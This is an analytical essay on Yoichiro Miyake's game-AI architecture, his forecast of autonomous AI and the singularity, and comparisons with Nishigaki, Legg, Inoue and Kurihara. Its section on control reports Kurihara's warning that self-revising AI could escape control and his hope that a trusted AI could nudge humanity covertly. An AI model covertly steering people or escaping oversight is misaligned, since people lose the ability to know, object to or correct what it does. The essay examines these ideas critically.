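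The character thus decides how to act but not always what to do. In an example from Synced, the meta-AI restrains the companions when the hero is in trouble, because if each judged for itself, they might all run to help. Taking orders doesn't by itself rule out autonomy, since human soldiers do it too. But a soldier can think an order stupid and refuse it, whereas the meta-AI changes the character's mode from outside, and the character's own judgement starts only after that.

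Miyake uses "autonomous" in two senses. In the thesis, all three parts count as autonomous AI because they sense and decide without a script for every scene. The May 2026 government slides still describe character AI as making autonomous judgements, but their stricter definition also requires self-designed learning. The characters of *Final Fantasy XV* clearly meet the thesis's definition but not the stricter one, because developers designed their behaviour in advance, and Synced's reporter noted that "not much complicated learning is involved".

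### What the thesis tested

Miyake gave a questionnaire to 26 people with game development experience to find out whether the three-part design changes how people design games. They first read about an older model, in which a navigation AI only helps characters find their way, and proposed new ideas for *Pac-Man* in their own words. They then read a second explanation, either of the older model again or of the three-part design, and proposed ideas again. The thesis compares these two groups, apparently to separate the effect of the new design from the effect of a second attempt. Miyake split the answers into words and mapped which words occurred together.

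People often proposed ideas that didn't use AI after reading about the older model, but after reading about the new one, they more often included the separate AIs and the cooperation between them. Miyake concludes that the model changes game design qualitatively.

The result is believable but modest. The sample of twenty-six is small, and people who have just read about three cooperating AIs are likely to write about cooperating AIs. A word map also can't show whether the resulting games would be better.

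*Final Fantasy XV* tested the design on a much larger scale. Miyake's team used it for every character's decisions, across dozens of kinds of monster, the soldiers and a few companions. Nine AI modes linked the meta-AI to the characters, at 5,978 places in the game, and spatial AI handled 135 types of query about positions. Monsters and soldiers had decision graphs three layers deep, while the companions' graphs had 15 layers. Miyake explains that a monster fights for only seconds or minutes, but a companion stays with the player for tens of hours.

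He also reports that the shared tools raised the team's technical level and made bugs easier to collect. Excluding the initial cost of the framework and tools, he estimates that the approach is tens to hundreds of times more efficient for making content than writing a script for each scene. Nobody made the same game without the design for comparison, so its benefits are hard to separate from the skill of a large and experienced team.

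None of these figures measures whether a character has a self, and Miyake doesn't say that they do. The thesis aims to improve game AI technology, game design and development efficiency. Cross (2018), in *The AI systems that govern Final Fantasy XV's believable NPCs*, gives the aims of the game's AI as believable characters and a living world. A companion who scolds the hero convincingly meets those aims even if it has no self to feel annoyed.

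Miyake could try to connect players' belief in a companion with the companion having a self. In the 2022 slides he cites the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who distinguished the "I" that acts from the "me" that forms as a person takes in how others see them. Players certainly treat the companions as somebody, but to have a "me" in Mead's sense, a companion would have to take in that view of itself and change because of it, which the thesis doesn't test for.

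### Nishigaki's objection

The information scholar Toru Nishigaki, in *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era* (*kokoro* means mind or heart), gives a reason to think that no amount of such engineering would be enough. He argues that all organisms have biological autonomy because their behaviour follows rules that they determine themselves, by reference to themselves, so nobody outside can predict it accurately, even in principle. Machines act only as people direct or program them. Some AI is complex and opaque enough to look autonomous, which Nishigaki calls pseudo-autonomy. He concludes that it is impracticable to treat machines as having free will or to hold them accountable for, say, a wrong diagnosis.

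The companions in *Final Fantasy XV* fit his description of a machine very well, since developers drew their decision graphs and the meta-AI sets their modes. An unpredictable machine wouldn't refute him either, because he says that autonomy makes behaviour unpredictable, and other things can too, such as a random number generator.

Miyake's best reply would start from an idea in both the 2019 and the 2022 slides, where he describes thinking as "information metabolism". A body takes in matter, turns it into itself and gives matter back, and in his diagram a mind does the same with information. If living things are autonomous because they constantly remake themselves, then a machine that constantly remade itself out of information might be autonomous too, no matter who first switched it on. Organisms don't choose their genes, so getting its first rules from elsewhere can't disqualify a machine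 from being autonomous.

The weak point in this reply is that information passing through a *Final Fantasy XV* companion changes its memory but not the decision graph its developers drew, whereas a cell's metabolism produces the membrane and enzymes that carry it out. A learning system comes closer, since training changes the network that makes the decisions, though people still usually choose what counts as success. For the reply to work, the machine would also have to revise its own standard of success, and do so to keep itself going. Miyake comes close to asking for such a machine when he asks how to give an AI worldly desires.

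He doesn't make this reply in the 2019 or 2022 slides, which never mention Nishigaki. He has thought about the subject, since the contents of his January 2019 lecture, *デジハリ講義 第7回「人工知能と哲学」* ("Digital Hollywood Lecture 7: AI and Philosophy"), posted by miyayou (2019), include a chapter on the origin of life and intelligence and one titled "Reflex or autonomy?" But an analogy between thinking and metabolism doesn't answer Nishigaki until somebody shows a machine in which the information does for the program what food does for a cell.

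## His forecast of general AI and the singularity

Miyake expects the kind of AI he thinks is missing today to arrive in the 2030s. He dates it slightly differently in two diagrams in the May 2026 slides.

### The timeline

In one diagram, Miyake stacks five layers of technology and gives each a starting decade: computer hardware (1940s), applications (1960s), intelligent applications (2010s), AI agents (2020s) and autonomous AI (2030s). An intelligent application is ordinary software that performs some intellectual function, such as a photo program that recognises faces.

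Miyake gives no separate dates for the four things that technology acquires along the way, from the flexibility of software to autonomy. But they match the four steps between the layers, so he probably means that subjectivity is coming with the agents of the 2020s and that autonomy will come in the 2030s.

In the other diagram, intelligent applications have existed since the 1970s and advanced rapidly in the 2020s. Agents have existed since the 1990s and have advanced rapidly since 2025. Autonomous AI doesn't exist yet but is forecast to advance by leaps in the 2030s. The dates for agents are easy to reconcile, since a technology can exist for decades before it takes off. The dates for intelligent applications are harder to reconcile, because Miyake puts their rise in the 2010s in one place and the 2020s in the other, so his decades are clearly approximate.

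Only the part about autonomous AI is really a forecast, since agents were already advancing quickly when he presented the slides. He gives no probability for it and doesn't say when in the decade such a system would first appear.

Whether autonomous AI exists yet also depends on which of his definitions applies. If it is just an agent that isn't limited to a single function, a language model that can book a trip, fix a program and check a contract arguably qualifies already. It doesn't qualify under his table of three elements, which also requires self-designed learning.

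He probably intends the stricter definition. According to the ministry's minutes of the May meeting, Miyake said that present AI only solves problems within a given frame, but that a future autonomous AI will set its own frames, act with subjectivity, change itself and work in teams with people. Officials wrote this summary, so the wording may not be his. It is still useful because it limits the claim about given frames to present AI, while on some of the slides he makes that claim about AI in general.

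### A different singularity

The singularity is best known for its predicted date. 松田 (2014), in *2045 年問題* ("The 2045 Problem"), reports the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that computers will surpass humankind around 2045. Masahiko Tsukamoto, who introduced a special feature on the singularity in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan in January 2015, thought people often overlooked the runaway scientific progress that would follow.

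Miyake defines the singularity as a new stage in the relationship between humans and AI. Directly below this definition, he writes that AI already surpasses people at closed problems. He may have put the two statements together because AI overtakes people at different problems at different times, so there is no single moment when it overtakes them.

He illustrates the new stage with a diagram of "augmented humans" and autonomous AI. For augmented humans, AI extends a person's intelligence and five senses, with the person at the centre. Autonomous AI is a new intelligence produced by integrating agents into one being. The two learn from each other. A "singularity line" appears to separate the present relationship from a "higher" one, with the word "update" between them.

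An older idea of his may explain what would be higher about it. In both the 2019 deck and the May slides, Miyake draws AI as an extension of a person, filling small frames that the person hands over. He comments that this isn't cooperation, because cooperating means working together while remaining separate beings. A spell-checker extends a writer in this sense, while a colleague who objects that the draft answers the wrong question is cooperating. If this is the change he has in mind, the singularity requires autonomous AI, because a system that can't leave its frame can't object to that frame. He doesn't make that connection on the slides.

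On the chart of closed and open problems, he marks the range of problems that AI will eventually cover, then the range that people are good at, and then adds the label "complete singularity". Presumably the singularity is complete when AI's range includes the human one. This is close to the usual idea of AI surpassing people, so he keeps that idea but moves it to a later, undated stage.

The redefinition is useful because people can observe a relationship and partly choose it. A hospital, for example, can decide whether its doctors may overrule a diagnostic program, regardless of how the program scores on a test. But Miyake gives no threshold for a "new stage", so one could date it to when people started asking chatbots for advice or to a future time when an AI can own property.

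The redefinition also leaves out the runaway progress that Tsukamoto described, although Miyake's own forecast includes its main ingredient, an AI that changes itself. Such an AI might get better at changing itself. Miyake may think that this won't lead to runaway progress, or that the relationship matters more, but redefining the word isn't an argument for either view.

It is hard to tell whether his position has changed. In the 2019 deck, he asks whether AI will eliminate jobs and answers by listing a game developer's daily activities, including email, design documents, arguments and advice on a colleague's personal troubles. He concludes that AI will take over some share of the work, that teams pairing people with AI will win, and that developers should design AI to work with people instead of alone. His emphasis on cooperation therefore dates back to at least 2019. The slides on jobs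 don't mention the singularity or give a date for general AI, so they don't show whether he then expected general AI sooner or later than he does now.

### A society of agents

Miyake's picture of the coming society starts from the complaint that people have to master many computer applications. He expects a single agent to serve each user instead and generate what the user needs.

Relations between people would then change from person–person to person–AI–AI–person. If two friends wanted to have dinner, for example, their agents might compare diaries, choose a restaurant and book a table. This would save the friends some trouble, but they would miss the phone call in which one might have mentioned that she was moving abroad.

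A "mother AI" would create agents by giving them knowledge and dissolve them by drawing the knowledge back out. While they existed, the agents would exchange knowledge with one another and talk to people. An agent that had helped a family move house could then disappear, while the mother AI kept what the agent had learned about removal firms for the next family. The mother AI would also keep what the agent had learned about the first family, so it would matter a great deal who controlled the mother AI, which the diagram doesn't cover. If agents ever had the kind of self that Miyake wants to give machines, dissolving one would need more justification than closing an application.

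The city is the largest intelligence in this society. Miyake extends his three-part game design to it, with a meta-AI for the whole city and other AIs for traffic and for each district. The next level down has AIs for individual buildings, roads and squares, and the level below that has people, robots, drones and digital avatars. Higher levels restrain lower ones or delegate to them, and lower levels report back. He apparently regards the network of AI agents as the city's consciousness, the network of things it acts through as its unconscious, and the physical city as its body.

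In his University of Tokyo statement, Miyake explains how such a city could protect its residents. Its AI would use a digital twin, a virtual copy of the city, to simulate the near future in a game engine. Before a flood, the AI could simulate the rising water, then have one district's AI close an underpass and the AIs in the buildings send people upstairs. He thinks cities on the Moon and Mars will need this architecture too.

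This is a believable use of game technology, but a city is much harder to direct than a game. The director in *Left 4 Dead* has one aim, to manage the players' tension, and if it sends too many zombies the players can start again. Residents of a city want different things. Closing a road to cars may help a school but ruin the garage opposite. At the May meeting, Miyake was asked how games differ from digital society. He answered that a game's story and roles gather its problems together independently of reality, while the real world and digital space extend each other. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle who would choose the city AI's aims.

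In June 2026 the ministry's secretariat summarised the future Miyake forecast as people and city AI cooperating through agents. At the May meeting, a member named Fujimoto had asked what work would be left for human staff if their boss and some of their colleagues were AIs. Miyake replied that AI has great difficulty grasping human society, so people would use skills such as planning and negotiation to define requirements and settle specifications, which he described as closing the frame. For instance, if a client asked for a better website, a person would work out that the real problem was customers giving up at the payment page, and AI could then take over.

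That answer suits the agents of the 2020s better than the autonomous AI of the 2030s. If autonomous AI can set its own frames, it should also be able to close them. Miyake could reply that frames involving human society will remain too hard for it, but then his autonomous AI would be less general than the name he gives it implies.

### Legg, Inoue and Kurihara

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given an earlier date. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can.

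Much of the gap between Legg and Miyake comes from their definitions. Suppose a company released a system in late 2027 that handled any desk job as well as an ordinary person but did nothing until somebody asked. Legg's minimal AGI would have arrived on time, but Miyake could still say autonomous AI didn't exist.

They also seem to disagree about pace. Miyake wrote in May 2026 that AI basically cannot respond to general situations, while Legg sees a 65% chance that AI will match the typical human range by the end of 2027. If Miyake expects AI to reach that range only when autonomous AI arrives, their forecasts are at least two years apart, or about twelve if he means the end of the 2030s. Legg's forecast also leaves a 35% chance of 2028 or later, which makes the disagreement milder.

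Forecasts can also give similar dates for different kinds of AI. In *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("How We Will Work in the Society of 2050"), slides for the same ministry, the economist Tomohiro Inoue (井上) recalls predicting in his 2016 book that general AI would appear around 2030. That is close to Miyake's date, but Inoue defines general AI as AI that can do most of what an average worker does on a computer, and such a system needs no aims of its own.

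The forecast closest to Miyake's is by Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who was president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence when he wrote it. In *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* ("Social Change Through Human–AI Coexistence"), an article for a ministry journal, he argues that seventy years of AI as a tool are ending and that the age of autonomous general AI is beginning. He compares ChatGPT to a penknife with many blades, whose owner has to choose the right one, and an autonomous AI to a penknife that understands the situation and chooses the blade itself.

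Kurihara argues that the AI needs a purpose to do that. People would give it a broad one, such as keeping the house clean, and it would set the smaller goals and decide when to act. He gives no year but expects the necessary abilities fairly soon. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 already did part of what Kurihara describes by choosing its own experiments for research tasks that people had set. Kurihara's AI would have to do less on its own than Miyake's, since people would still set its broad purpose, so it could arrive years earlier even if the two men agreed about the pace of progress.

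### The missing question of control

Kurihara also warns that if AI could rewrite its own purposes, people might lose control of it completely. Miyake forecasts a very similar AI, one that sets its own frames and changes itself, but he attaches no warning.

In the May slides, Miyake asks how humans and AI should relate. The question appears on a slide about Japan's ageing population, where robots and AI support a society with fewer young people. None of the 135 slides deals with loss of control over AI. The minutes don't record him discussing it, although members asked other speakers about AI manipulating people's choices and raised the use of AI to select targets in war. This is poor evidence that he thinks the risk is small, because the minutes are a summary and he may well have addressed it in a book or an interview.

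His designs do contain some means of control. The mother AI can dissolve an agent, and the city's upper levels can restrain the lower ones. These controls would help with a faulty traffic program but not with a fault at the top level. The city diagram also shows a person next to the words "report" and "order", but it is unclear from the labels who gives the orders.

Kurihara is less cautious about AI guiding people. He recalls the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, in which the Monkey King flies to what he thinks is the end of the world and finds that its pillars are the Buddha's fingers. Kurihara thinks the Buddha's mistake was to reveal himself. He hopes that a trusted AI could watch over humanity and nudge it without people noticing. Miyake's city AI could do this too, and residents couldn't object to a nudge they didn't know about.

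### What would count by the mid-2030s

The best evidence for Miyake's forecast would be an AI system that people left in charge of something broad, such as a school's buildings and timetable. It would have to find problems nobody had mentioned, arrange its own training to deal with them, and do the same in unrelated fields. A single demonstration in 2034 would support his claim that such AI can exist, but his claim that AI will advance by leaps would also require later systems to improve quickly and come into ordinary use.

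If the most capable systems of 2035 still depended on people to set their tasks and design their training, that would be strong but not conclusive evidence against Miyake's forecast, which covers the whole decade. Observers would also have to find out why, because companies or governments might have decided that AI with its own aims was too dangerous to build. In that case, Miyake would have been wrong about what society would allow but possibly right about the technology. His forecast would also be wrong if a system met his strict definition earlier than he expected, such as in 2028.

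The spread of agents would be much weaker evidence. By 2035, most people might book, buy and negotiate through agents, and cities might use AI to manage floods, without any of those systems choosing its own problems. That would confirm a good part of the agent-based society he predicts, but it wouldn't support his forecast of autonomous AI.

His forecast of the singularity is harder to check because he sets no threshold for it. Based on his own idea of cooperation, a reasonable threshold would be that organisations routinely let an AI dispute its assigned task and sometimes change their plans as a result.
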